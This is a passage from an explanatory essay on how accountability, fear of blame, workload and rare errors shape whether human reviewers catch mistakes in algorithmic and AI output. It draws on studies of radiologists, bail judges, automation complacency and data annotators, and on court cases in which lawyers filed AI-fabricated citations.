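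Both teams conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI, which is good if the AI gives good advice. But their results also mean that a doctor who suspects an error in conventional-looking advice has a legal reason to keep quiet. Tobia and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that if a doctor is confident enough that the advice will harm the patient, the chance of causing harm should outweigh the legal advantage of following it.

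### Mock verdicts against radiologists

Bernstein's group asked people to take sides in a lawsuit, which is closer to reaching a verdict than rating reasonableness is. The group gave more than 1,300 people two cases in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing something on a scan (Garris, 2025, *Fault Lines*). In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding. Nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had not. Sharing a mistake with the AI therefore made little difference to the radiologist's position, but overruling a correct AI result made it much worse.

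Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal. In the version where the AI also missed the bleeding, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to one-third. Bernstein told Garris that people who know AI makes mistakes also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. A hospital that records its system's error rate could show those records to a jury, and its radiologists might then have less to fear from disagreeing with the AI.

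In the group's next experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people considered the same kind of missed brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the result. In the single-reading version, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% in the two-reading version. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the published percentages give 41%.

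The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, and the patient suffered the same harm, so mock jurors were apparently responding to evidence that the radiologist had looked at the scan independently. If hospitals adopt independent first readings, the practice could encourage real verification, but it could also encourage a quick reading for the record. Even a careful first reading has a drawback, since Tetlock's experiments found that people who have already stated a position tend to defend it. A radiologist who has written "no bleeding" may find it harder to accept a correct AI finding of bleeding.

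In both experiments, the radiologist mistakenly dismissed a correct warning. Following a false alarm usually leads to another scan and some anxiety rather than a lawsuit. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to follow almost every warning. Similarly, Bernstein's radiologists sent more healthy patients for scans when they expected the AI's result to stay on file. Grayson Baird, a member of the research team, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that patients pay for the resulting follow-up tests, and so does everyone else through the cost of health care.

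### Why judges and doctors fare differently

The radiology results are hard to reconcile with those of Ozer and colleagues, who found only slightly more blame for a judge who rejected correct advice, and no significant increase in their second experiment. One possible reason is that the bleeding was already on the scan and the AI had found it, so people could see afterwards what the radiologist had missed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality clearly enough for jurors to see it, it is hard to persuade them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. The judge, by contrast, had to predict something that had not happened yet, so an algorithm that recommended prison was not reporting a fact the judge had overlooked.

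This does not explain Tobia's results, because a recommended dose is also partly a prediction. The professional's role may matter more there. People expect a judge to exercise personal judgment, and some of Ozer's respondents objected when the judge seemed not to. The hospital used the cancer doctor's tool routinely, and participants knew it had regulatory approval, so ignoring it may have looked more like ignoring a laboratory test.

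Ozer and colleagues also asked how much people blamed the judge, while the researchers in the medical studies asked whether the doctor had acted reasonably or met a duty of care. People can blame a judge for a death without thinking the decision was unreasonable at the time. Asking about reasonableness also invites people to compare the doctor with other doctors, and Tobia's participants thought most doctors would be more likely to accept the AI's advice than to reject it.

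The studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The 1.22-point advantage in Tobia's study is 20% of the rating scale's range. The 0.42 points in the US replication are 7%, about the same size as the effects that Ozer and colleagues considered too small to matter much. Only Bernstein's experiments found a large penalty, and in those the AI had detected something visible on the image. Verdicts from mock jurors who read a summary may differ from those of a real jury, which would hear expert witnesses argue both sides.

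### Algorithmic recommendations as cover for judges

A reviewer's behaviour depends on the blame she expects, whether or not she would receive it. Many professionals expect a lot of blame. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of Society of Breast Imaging members in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told The New Yorker that potential liability would make him unlikely to go against an AI system's judgment that a student might be suicidal. But changes in decisions are stronger evidence than stated fears, and some of the best evidence of such changes comes from courts.

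Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges already received a score predicting whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not set money bail, which defendants must post to leave jail, for anyone with a low or moderate score. Those were scores from 0 to 13 on a scale that ran to 24, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The way the score was calculated did not change.

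Lenient decisions rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones, although the new recommendation should have changed nothing if judges used the algorithm only as information about risk. Some of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores, since the new policy also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she found that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

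She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A score could give a judge little new information about them, but lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. The penalties in the earlier illustration show how this could work. Suppose a judge's penalty is 3F for releasing someone who goes on to offend and F for setting money bail needlessly. She then sets money bail whenever she thinks the risk is above 25%. If a recommendation to release cuts the first penalty to F, she sets money bail only when she thinks the risk is above 50%, even though her beliefs about the defendant have not changed.

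The data fit this explanation but also others. Judges may have treated the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, or followed it to save time, since bail decisions take only minutes. Albright's tests count against the idea that judges merely updated their predictions, but they don't directly measure how worried judges were about blame. In an abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright says more loosely that the results are consistent with recommendations changing the cost of certain decisions.

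A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that risk assessment tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This can be consistent with Albright's findings, because a change in the type of bail need not lead to a similar change in how many people are in jail. Albright's estimates are also averages, which can hide judges who barely responded.

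In Kentucky, the cover from blame seems to have made judges more lenient, but elections can make them harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct rates changed little.

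Judges facing election can lose their jobs, and this strong form of accountability increased their agreement with the algorithm without clearly improving the results. The change was short-lived, so it is hard to explain by anything the judges had learned about the algorithm, which they would not have forgotten after election day. Ozer's respondents said that they would not vote differently because a judge had ignored an algorithm, so these judges may have overestimated the electoral risk of ignoring it. But reading one short scenario is very different from living through a campaign in which an opponent keeps mentioning a particular crime.

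### Choosing an adviser who can take the blame

The idea that algorithms provide cover assumes that a decision maker can plausibly blame a machine. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested whether managers believe they can. They asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to forecast next year's sales of walking aids. Each manager received a forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI system and could adjust it. The researchers had deliberately produced the forecast with an unsuitable method, so managers who wanted to be accurate had good reason to change it.

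The managers expected to write a justification of at least 200 characters if their final forecast was off by more than 10%. The researchers exempted some of them if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it turned out to be. This gave those managers an easy way to pass responsibility to the adviser.

| Average | Human expert, no exception | Human expert, exception | AI, no exception | AI, exception |
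|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment to the advice | 5.05% | 2.76% | 5.18% | 5.99% |
| Error in the final forecast | 16.98% | 18.40% | 16.96% | 16.97% |

Managers adjusted the bad forecast only about half as much when they could blame a human expert. They didn't reduce their adjustments when they could blame an AI system, though those who felt more comfortable interacting with it behaved a little more as they did with the human. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers prefer an adviser whom their boss would accept as responsible.

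The evidence for these differences is fairly weak. Only 23 managers had both a human expert and the exception. The difference between human and AI was just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.059), and the evidence for an increase in forecast error was weaker still. The money at stake was also small, with total pay ranging from €1.25 to €1.92.

If the contrast is real, it need not contradict Albright. Kentucky's judges could point to a public institution, because state policy had set the recommendation they were following, while Aschauer's managers could point only to forecasting software. A reviewer may find it easier to deflect blame onto an AI system when her employer requires her to use it than when she has chosen to consult it.

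The experiment also reproduces a common office rule that people must explain themselves when they depart from the system but not when they accept its output. Aschauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Fildes and Goodwin in which forecasters who had to explain their adjustments in writing made fewer and smaller ones. An employer might welcome this, since pointless adjustments do harm, but a reviewer who must write a paragraph to reject an output and only click once to accept it has more work to do for every override, including the correct ones. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove the imbalance, though reviewers would still be tempted to use a stock sentence.

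Aschauer and colleagues describe other examples of people passing on responsibility, including research on blame avoidance by Artinger and colleagues (2019). Stout and colleagues (2014) found that people who expected to justify their travel arrangements preferred to leave the decision to automated software. Here accountability increased reliance on automation before there was any output to check.

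### When deferring is the better decision

Deference may be less worrying if the machine is usually more accurate than the reviewer. A reviewer who follows it out of fear may then make better decisions than one who relies on her own judgment. People who abandoned the formula for predicting honours students made less accurate predictions as a result, whatever their motives.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. Anything that made these judges more reluctant to override, including fear of blame, would probably have improved their accuracy.

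The illustration is consistent with this reply if the reviewer is overconfident. The 75% threshold looked too high on the assumption that she judged her own certainty correctly. Suppose instead that when she feels 75% sure that an output is wrong, she is right only half the time. A penalty that stops her from overriding below that level then sets the threshold at the point that maximizes accuracy.

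But a penalty deters well-informed reviewers as well as overconfident ones. One judge in ten did no worse than the algorithm when overriding it, and a general fear of blame would discourage that judge as much as the other nine. It would also discourage the others in the cases an organisation employs them for, where they know something the algorithm does not, such as what a defendant has just told them in court.

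Angelova's election study also gives a reason to doubt that deferring to an algorithm out of fear improves decisions much. If most overrides were no better than random, following the algorithm more closely before an election might have been expected to reduce misconduct, but misconduct hardly changed. Even where deference does improve accuracy, it doesn't correct the algorithm's own errors. An employer satisfied with that accuracy could save money by letting the algorithm decide without human sign-off.

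## Checking under heavy workload and rare errors

Fear of blame can stop a reviewer from acting on a mistake she finds in a program's output, but she may also have too little time to find many mistakes. If wrong outputs are rare, even a reviewer who wants to check everything will spend most of her time on correct ones.

### How many errors a reviewer can reach

The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the insurance reviewer receives 400 claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Some real reviewers have had only a few seconds. The program gets 12 of the 400 wrong, or 3%. A full check, in which she opens the file and compares the documents with the program's conclusion, takes six minutes.

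If she does nothing but full checks, she completes 80 and has to approve the other 320 unread. If the wrong outputs are scattered at random, her 80 checks include 2.4 of the 12 on average. Each wrong output she finds takes about 33 checks, or three hours and 20 minutes. Checking all 400 claims would take 40 hours, so the employer would need five reviewers instead of one.

Accountability could still make a large difference. If she would otherwise check ten claims a day, and expecting to be questioned makes her check 80, she reaches 2.4 wrong outputs a day instead of 0.3. But no amount of motivation will let her reach all 12, and she is still answerable for the nine or ten she had no time to find.

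She could do better by concentrating on doubtful claims. Suppose she looks at every claim for 15 seconds, which takes 100 minutes, and sets aside the 100 that seem most doubtful. She then has time to check 63 of those 100. If the pile contains nine of the 12 wrong outputs, she will reach 5.7 wrong outputs on average. If the quick look doesn't help her identify wrong outputs, she will reach only 1.9, fewer than if she had skipped it and checked claims at random all day. The quick look is worth doing only if claims in the pile are at least about 1.3 times as likely to be wrong as the average claim.

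| How the reviewer spends eight hours | Full checks | Wrong outputs reached (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Full checks on random claims | 80 | 2.4 |
| A 15-second look at every claim that tells her nothing, then full checks | 63 | 1.9 |
| A 15-second look that puts 9 wrong outputs in a pile of 100, then full checks | 63 | 5.7 |
| The program makes the same pile for her, then full checks | 80 | 7.2 |
| A 20-second written reason for every claim, and full checks on random claims | 57 | 1.7 |

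If the program reported how confident it was in each output, it could make the pile itself and save her the 100 minutes. That would not help with errors the program makes confidently. In the example, three wrong outputs are outside the pile, so they go through however hard she works.

Accountability might improve her choice of claims to check by making her think about which approvals she would struggle to defend. It might also steer her towards claims that someone is likely to question, such as large ones, whether or not the program often gets those wrong. In the last row, having to write a reason for every decision takes more than two hours of her day, so she finds fewer errors than she would without the rule, unless writing the reasons makes her notice something.

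### Monitoring alongside other tasks

People doing several tasks at once may also check less than their time allows. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed the same for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

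After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected its failures much less often than those whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability. They could evidently see the failures, so competing tasks probably drew their attention away.

Parasuraman and colleagues did not vary accountability, but their result matters for interpreting the experiments that did. A difference that takes 20 minutes to appear would not have shown up in Wilkins's hospital game, which lasted 16 minutes. The result also gives reason to hope that accountability improves monitoring, since it ought to help people who can do a task but are neglecting it. But people who give more attention to monitoring have less for steering and fuel management. The students whom Skitka's group made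 accountable for speed or tracking handled this trade-off by checking less.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this kind of neglect occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it. An insurance reviewer's claims also compete for her attention, even though she has no separate manual task such as flying an aircraft, because time spent on one claim leaves less for the rest.

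In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) directly measured how participants checked an automated aid's diagnoses. Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, and when something went wrong, the aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The readings that would confirm or contradict the diagnosis were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then stayed visible for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four particular readings were enough to verify the diagnosis, so the researchers could compare the checking participants did with the checking they needed to do.

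In two earlier experiments of this kind, 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Those who did had generally been accepting its diagnoses without verifying them properly, and only a minority made the error after looking at all the necessary readings. This supports Skitka's view that most commission errors come from not looking, the cause that accountability seems best suited to remove.

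Participants who had seen the aid fail, for example in training, checked more than those who had not. The 75% figure comes from Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, in which 24 people either experienced missed alarms during training or were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors. Participants seem to have learned to watch for faults that the aid did not announce, but they kept trusting its diagnosis of the faults it did announce. A reviewer whose supervisor has questioned her about one kind of mistake may likewise become careful about that kind only.

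### Rare errors

Besides lack of time, the rarity of errors can itself make reviewers miss them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment modelled on baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered images for a target. Observers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later work by Wolfe's group suggested that observers who rarely find a target become less willing to report one, which makes them miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

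Some of the extra misses may be hasty key presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could go back and correct their last answer. Wolfe's group replied with a more complicated search task, in which letting people correct their answers did not eliminate the extra misses. Reviewers usually have some chance to reopen a file, but little reason to unless something later makes them doubt their decision.

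These experiments apply to automated output only by analogy, because spotting a wrong claim decision is a different task from spotting a knife in a suitcase. The analogy still matters for the experiments on AI advice, where errors were usually common. Haduong and Smith's model was wrong on about half of its reviews, and even Bernstein's radiologists saw 12 wrong results in 90. If people look less carefully when errors are rare, these studies probably overstate how well a reviewer would catch the errors of a program that is wrong 3% of the time.

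When errors are rare, the reviewer also seldom gets the reward of finding one. In the example of the 400 claims, the chance that 33 full checks in a row will find no error is more than one in three, so she can easily spend a morning checking carefully and find that the program was right every time. This is an argument for process accountability, because expecting to explain her method gives her a reason to check when the work itself rarely does.

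### Time pressure and the effort of rejecting

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate. Each time, participants judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

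The researchers counted automation bias only when a person's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, and the person then moved to the wrong side along with the AI. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%. Nineteen of those cases came from images with a countdown and 19 from images without one. Time pressure therefore made no observed difference to how often automation bias occurred, though there were too few cases to reveal a modest effect.

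Time pressure did make people rely on the AI more. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. When they wrongly followed the AI across the threshold, their estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues treat the larger errors as a sign that pressure makes the bias more severe, but the comparison rests on the same 38 cases, and they did not test it for statistical significance.

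The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right and a commission error was impossible, so the rate among wrong AI estimates must be higher. But pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and some may have crossed the threshold two weeks later even without AI. A second unaided session would have shown how many. Overall, participants' estimates were closer to the truth with AI than without it, but the AI session always came second, so some of the gain could be practice.

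Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists at work face a pile of specimens rather than a countdown on each one. A person facing a countdown can only think faster, but a person with a pile can decide which cases deserve more time. Accountability could change that decision, because the person expects to be questioned later.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how the effort of rejecting an output affects annotation, the work of labelling data for computers to learn from. Each of the 2,784 online workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Half of the workers also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the other half only had to click.

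Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer values. As the researchers had predicted, they let more wrong values through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% for workers who had to supply the figure and 66% for those who did not, and this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. The abstract mentions that the requirement reduced engagement and made people accept more wrong suggestions, but not that they rejected fewer correct ones.

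Whether fewer wrong rejections justify more missed errors depends on how common errors are. Beck and colleagues scored each worker on seven values, four of which were wrong. The reviewer's 400 claims include 388 correct outputs and only 12 wrong ones, so cutting the rate of wrong rejections by one percentage point prevents about four of them, while raising the rate of missed errors by one point adds about a tenth of a missed error. With those changes, a rule would improve overall accuracy, and its benefits would outweigh its harms unless a missed error did more than about 32 times the harm of a wrong rejection. But it would also make the reviewer worse at catching errors, which is the purpose of the review.

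Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave in the same way if rejecting an AI recommendation required extra documents and a justification. Many accountability rules have such requirements, and the finding that forecasters made fewer adjustments when they had to explain them suggests that loan officers may behave in the same way. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether outputs are right and another correct those it rejects, so that nobody makes more work for themselves by finding a mistake.

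### When light monitoring makes sense

When checking is slow and errors are rare, people may be right to check little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar argument in 2000, in response to research on complacency such as the 1993 flight simulation. Someone monitoring several things has to look away from each of them some of the time. The best possible monitor would look at a very reliable system only occasionally, so would sometimes be looking elsewhere when it failed. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To show that people checked too little, a researcher has to work out how much checking would have been best and show that they did less.

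In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea from cognitive science to explain why people accept the output of language models. People have limited time and mental capacity, and when a task demands more than they have, they may rely on the output without verifying it.

The Berlin experiments partly answer Moray and Inagaki by setting a standard for how much checking a diagnosis needed and finding that many people fell short of it. But that standard was the amount of checking needed to be sure, which may not be worth the effort. Participants in the 2012 version also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute. Someone who knew the aid was nearly always right and skipped a check to keep up with the other work may have been dividing their time sensibly.

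Whether it is rational to skip checks when errors are rare depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose the reviewer's time costs her employer $30 an hour. A six-minute check then costs $3, and at 33 checks per error, each wrong output found costs about $100. If a wrong refusal deprives a claimant of $5,000, checking every claim is easily worth it to the claimant, and to the employer if the employer eventually has to pay. But the reviewer gains nothing from the $5,000. Checking slows her morning and lowers her place on her manager's display, so approving quickly is rational for her even though it is wasteful overall.

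Accountability is most clearly justified here. It can make the reviewer share in the consequences of an error, which brings the amount of checking that is best for her closer to the amount that is best for everyone else. It works less well if her employer keeps her quota the same, because her time is already full and the employer has decided how much checking will take place by not hiring more reviewers.

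Another problem with rational monitoring is that the reviewer must know the program's error rate to work out how often to check, and she can learn it only from checks, her own or someone else's. Suppose a new type of claim arrives and the error rate doubles from 3% to 6%. If she makes 80 random checks a day, she would find about five wrong outputs on an average day instead of two or three, and might notice the change within a week. If she makes ten, she would find about one every two days instead of one every three, and could go on for months without suspecting that light monitoring, sensible when she started, may no longer be.

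### Looking without seeing

The example has so far assumed that a reviewer who opens the right file always recognises the mistake. Manzey and colleagues found signs that real checks are less reliable. Skitka had distinguished two causes of commission errors, failing to look and failing to believe. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment pointed to a third, in which some people seem to open the right readings without taking in what they show. The researchers compare this to "looking-but-not-seeing" and offer it as a suggestion from one experiment.

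Counting clicks, page views or minutes is a seriously flawed way to measure verification, because a reviewer can open every relevant reading without absorbing any of them and still have a perfect log. Under process accountability, she could truthfully say that she had looked at everything, and an auditor would have no reason to doubt her.

Inattention may explain part of this. People who expect to hear that the program is right may skim the evidence for confirmation, and expecting detailed questions could make them read it properly. But part of it is probably a lack of knowledge, which accountability does little to remedy. The annotation experiment shows how much a lack of knowledge can matter when people check an AI's work.

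Beck and colleagues planted different kinds of mistakes in the emissions figures. Workers caught 82% of the mistakes where a digit was wrong and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that required applying the rules for what counts as an emission, although every screen included a summary of the rules. In another table, the AI's value was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know that emissions from electricity can be calculated in two ways, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

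These workers do not seem to have missed the errors by rushing. They spent about as long on screens where the AI was wrong as on screens where it was right (54 and 55 seconds), and about as long on their wrong answers as on their right ones. The evidence on time is mixed, however. Workers who took longer over the whole task did somewhat better in the full statistical analysis, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero, and those who took longer also rejected more correct values. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, although it was only 75 pence.

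If the insurance reviewer caught errors of interpretation at the same rate as the online workers, her 80 full checks would still include 2.4 wrong outputs a day, but she would recognise fewer than one of them. If the errors were wrong digits, she would recognise about two. Holding her accountable would not close that gap, but teaching her the rules might, or giving difficult claims to someone who already knows them. The online workers were not insurance assessors, and a trained reviewer should do better on rules she uses every day. But the errors that remain in a good program's output may well be the difficult ones, because developers can remove obvious errors with simple automatic tests.

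Among the workers whom Beck and colleagues had surveyed a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who liked it. The survey came before the task, so the workers cannot have formed these attitudes from the AI's performance in the experiment, though sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Workers who saw three wrong values from the AI at the start did as well afterwards as those who saw three right ones. This seems to conflict with Manzey and colleagues, who found that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than its successes do. Ten tables may be too few for a worker to form a new opinion, or people may pay more attention to a failure in an alarm system than to a wrong number in a table.

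### Accountability and workload together

No published experiment seems to have varied accountability and workload together for people who review automated output, so nobody knows whether the gains that Skitka's group found with students would hold under a quota of 400 cases a day. Wilkins's hospital game switched between busy and quiet periods, but every participant went through both, and the game gave them no advice that they could check.

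Accountability is likely to help less under a quota. Accountable people often take longer to decide, as Aleksovska and colleagues found, and a reviewer with a quota cannot take longer over everything. If accountability makes the insurance reviewer spend nine minutes on each full check instead of six, she completes 53 checks instead of 80 and comes across 1.6 wrong outputs on average instead of 2.4. The longer checks are worthwhile only if they are at least 1.5 times as likely to reveal an error. That could be true for complicated claims but is unlikely for a wrong digit.

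Accountability could also help more when reviewers are busy. A reviewer without time to check every claim has to choose which to skip, and being accountable for accuracy might make her choose better. Based on the invented figures in the table, good choices could more than double the number of errors among the claims she checks, which is a larger gain than she could make by working harder once her day is full. An experiment to test this would have to record which cases people chose to check, as well as how many.

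There is almost as little evidence on how long the effects last. The gap between outcome-accountable and process-accountable forecasters grew over the ten months of Chang's tournament, so the kind of accountability can matter for at least that long. But those forecasters had no quota and received regular scores, and the experiments with automated aids lasted hours at most. Over several months, a reviewer might get into the habit of checking, or she might notice that nobody asks her to explain her decisions and check less.

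Such an experiment would be feasible, though rare errors make it expensive in a laboratory. Suppose reviewers catch 20% of wrong outputs, and an employer wants to know whether accountability raises this to 30%. By the usual statistical standards, each group would need to review about 290 wrong outputs. At 12 wrong outputs a day, that is about 24 days of one person's work per group, and more in practice because one reviewer's decisions tend to be similar. An employer with 100 reviewers could collect enough cases in a day or two if it knew which outputs were wrong, but it would need months to learn whether the improvement lasted.

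## Answerable reviewers in working systems

Some people already answer for the automated output they approve while carrying a full workload for months or years, a combination no experiment has tested. Court decisions, a software company's logs and a computer fault in a county's child-protection service give some idea of how they behave. This evidence can show whether unchecked errors persist when a named person signs for the output, and what an outsider would need to know to attribute them to automation bias, but it cannot isolate the effect of accountability because nobody assigned these people at random to be answerable or not.

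### Lawyers who sign fabricated citations

Lawyers in United States courts answer personally for the documents they sign. *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a ruling by a federal judge in Brooklyn that Rule 11 of the federal court rules requires lawyers to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they cite. The rule long predates the chatbots that many lawyers now use for research, which sometimes invent court cases.

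Courts also meet some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than most employers do. Lawyers know before they start writing that a judge will read their work. The judge is well informed and has an obvious right to ask questions, and the other side has good reason to look for mistakes.

The errors are also common. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. Someone who checked ten answers from a tool that was wrong 17% of the time would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one error. A lawyer who checks is therefore likely to learn how unreliable the tool is, while a claims reviewer can check carefully all morning and find no errors.

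A citation to a nonexistent case is also unusually clear evidence that nobody verified it. Manzey's participants may have opened the right readings without taking them in, but a lawyer who looks up an invented case will not find it. Misquotations are harder to interpret, because the lawyer may have opened the real case and misread it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in a 2026 decision that the problem now often takes the form of misquotations.

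Individual cases suggest several reasons why lawyers don't check AI output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the lawyers cited at least six invented decisions. When challenged, they stood by them and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk had found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. Although he had just seen the tool fail, he still believed, according to the court, that the corrected output was accurate.

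*Three Strikes and You're Out*, in the National Law Review, describes a New York case in which a lawyer let other people use his login to file documents he had neither written nor reviewed. The court sanctioned him and his client in September 2025, mainly for other misconduct. Invented cases kept appearing in the client's filings, including the one opposing a further request for sanctions in April 2026. The lawyer whose name was on these documents was legally accountable for them but had stopped reviewing them, and one penalty did not change that.

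### The count of court decisions

The best-known record of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Charlotin had identified 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 on 12 October, including 1,492 from the United States. *Commit or Abstain?* gives a slightly later total of 2,203.

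Most of the people in the American cases were representing themselves. Vaquill counted 587 US entries that involved a lawyer. The yearly number rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587, about one in five. Vaquill also found 158 entries with a sum of more than a dollar. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38, though these sums combine penalties with orders to pay the other side's legal fees.

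The headline total includes lawyers who were not punished. Some entries record only a warning, and in the Brooklyn case the judge found a clear breach of Rule 11 but imposed no sanction.

A lawyer's fine often depends on how the lawyer responds after someone finds the mistake. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In June, another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them for six months, and also suggested that early disclosure might have helped. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports a Delaware case in which the judge fined two lawyers $3,000. She found that the local lawyer had also broken the professional rules, but he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, and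 she did not fine him.

This is a sensible way to encourage honesty, but it gives lawyers a stronger reason to confess quickly than to check beforehand. The financial penalty alone may not make checking worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone will notice a false citation. A $3,000 penalty then costs $30 on average, while checking 20 citations at five minutes each takes an hour and 40 minutes. The 1 in 100 is invented, and the calculation leaves out damage to reputation, which most lawyers presumably fear more. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that the credibility of a lawyer caught this way is "in tatters".

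### The missing denominator

These cases show that some answerable professionals file AI output without checking it. They do not show how common this is, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. The 361 entries for 2026 would represent about one in 140 AI-assisted filings if US lawyers made 50,000 over the same period, and about one in 2,800 if they made a million. Both totals are guesses, and the database is consistent with either.

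The numerator is incomplete too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, says that many false citations probably go unnoticed, judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to find online. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also says that the only visible cases are those in which someone caught the error and a court reported it.

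Court records can't provide an override rate, because a lawyer who looks up a citation, finds that it is false and deletes it leaves no trace in them. If 99 lawyers in 100 do this, accountability may be working very well. The records also usually omit how many cases a lawyer was handling and how long they spent on the brief, although AFP reports that Charlotin's data show time pressure making the problem worse.

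Comparing groups of lawyers does not solve this problem. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 US cases from the database and found that 90% of the law firms were solo practices or small firms. Lawyers without colleagues or library staff may check less, but small firms may also file most of the documents in the kinds of dispute where these errors come to light.

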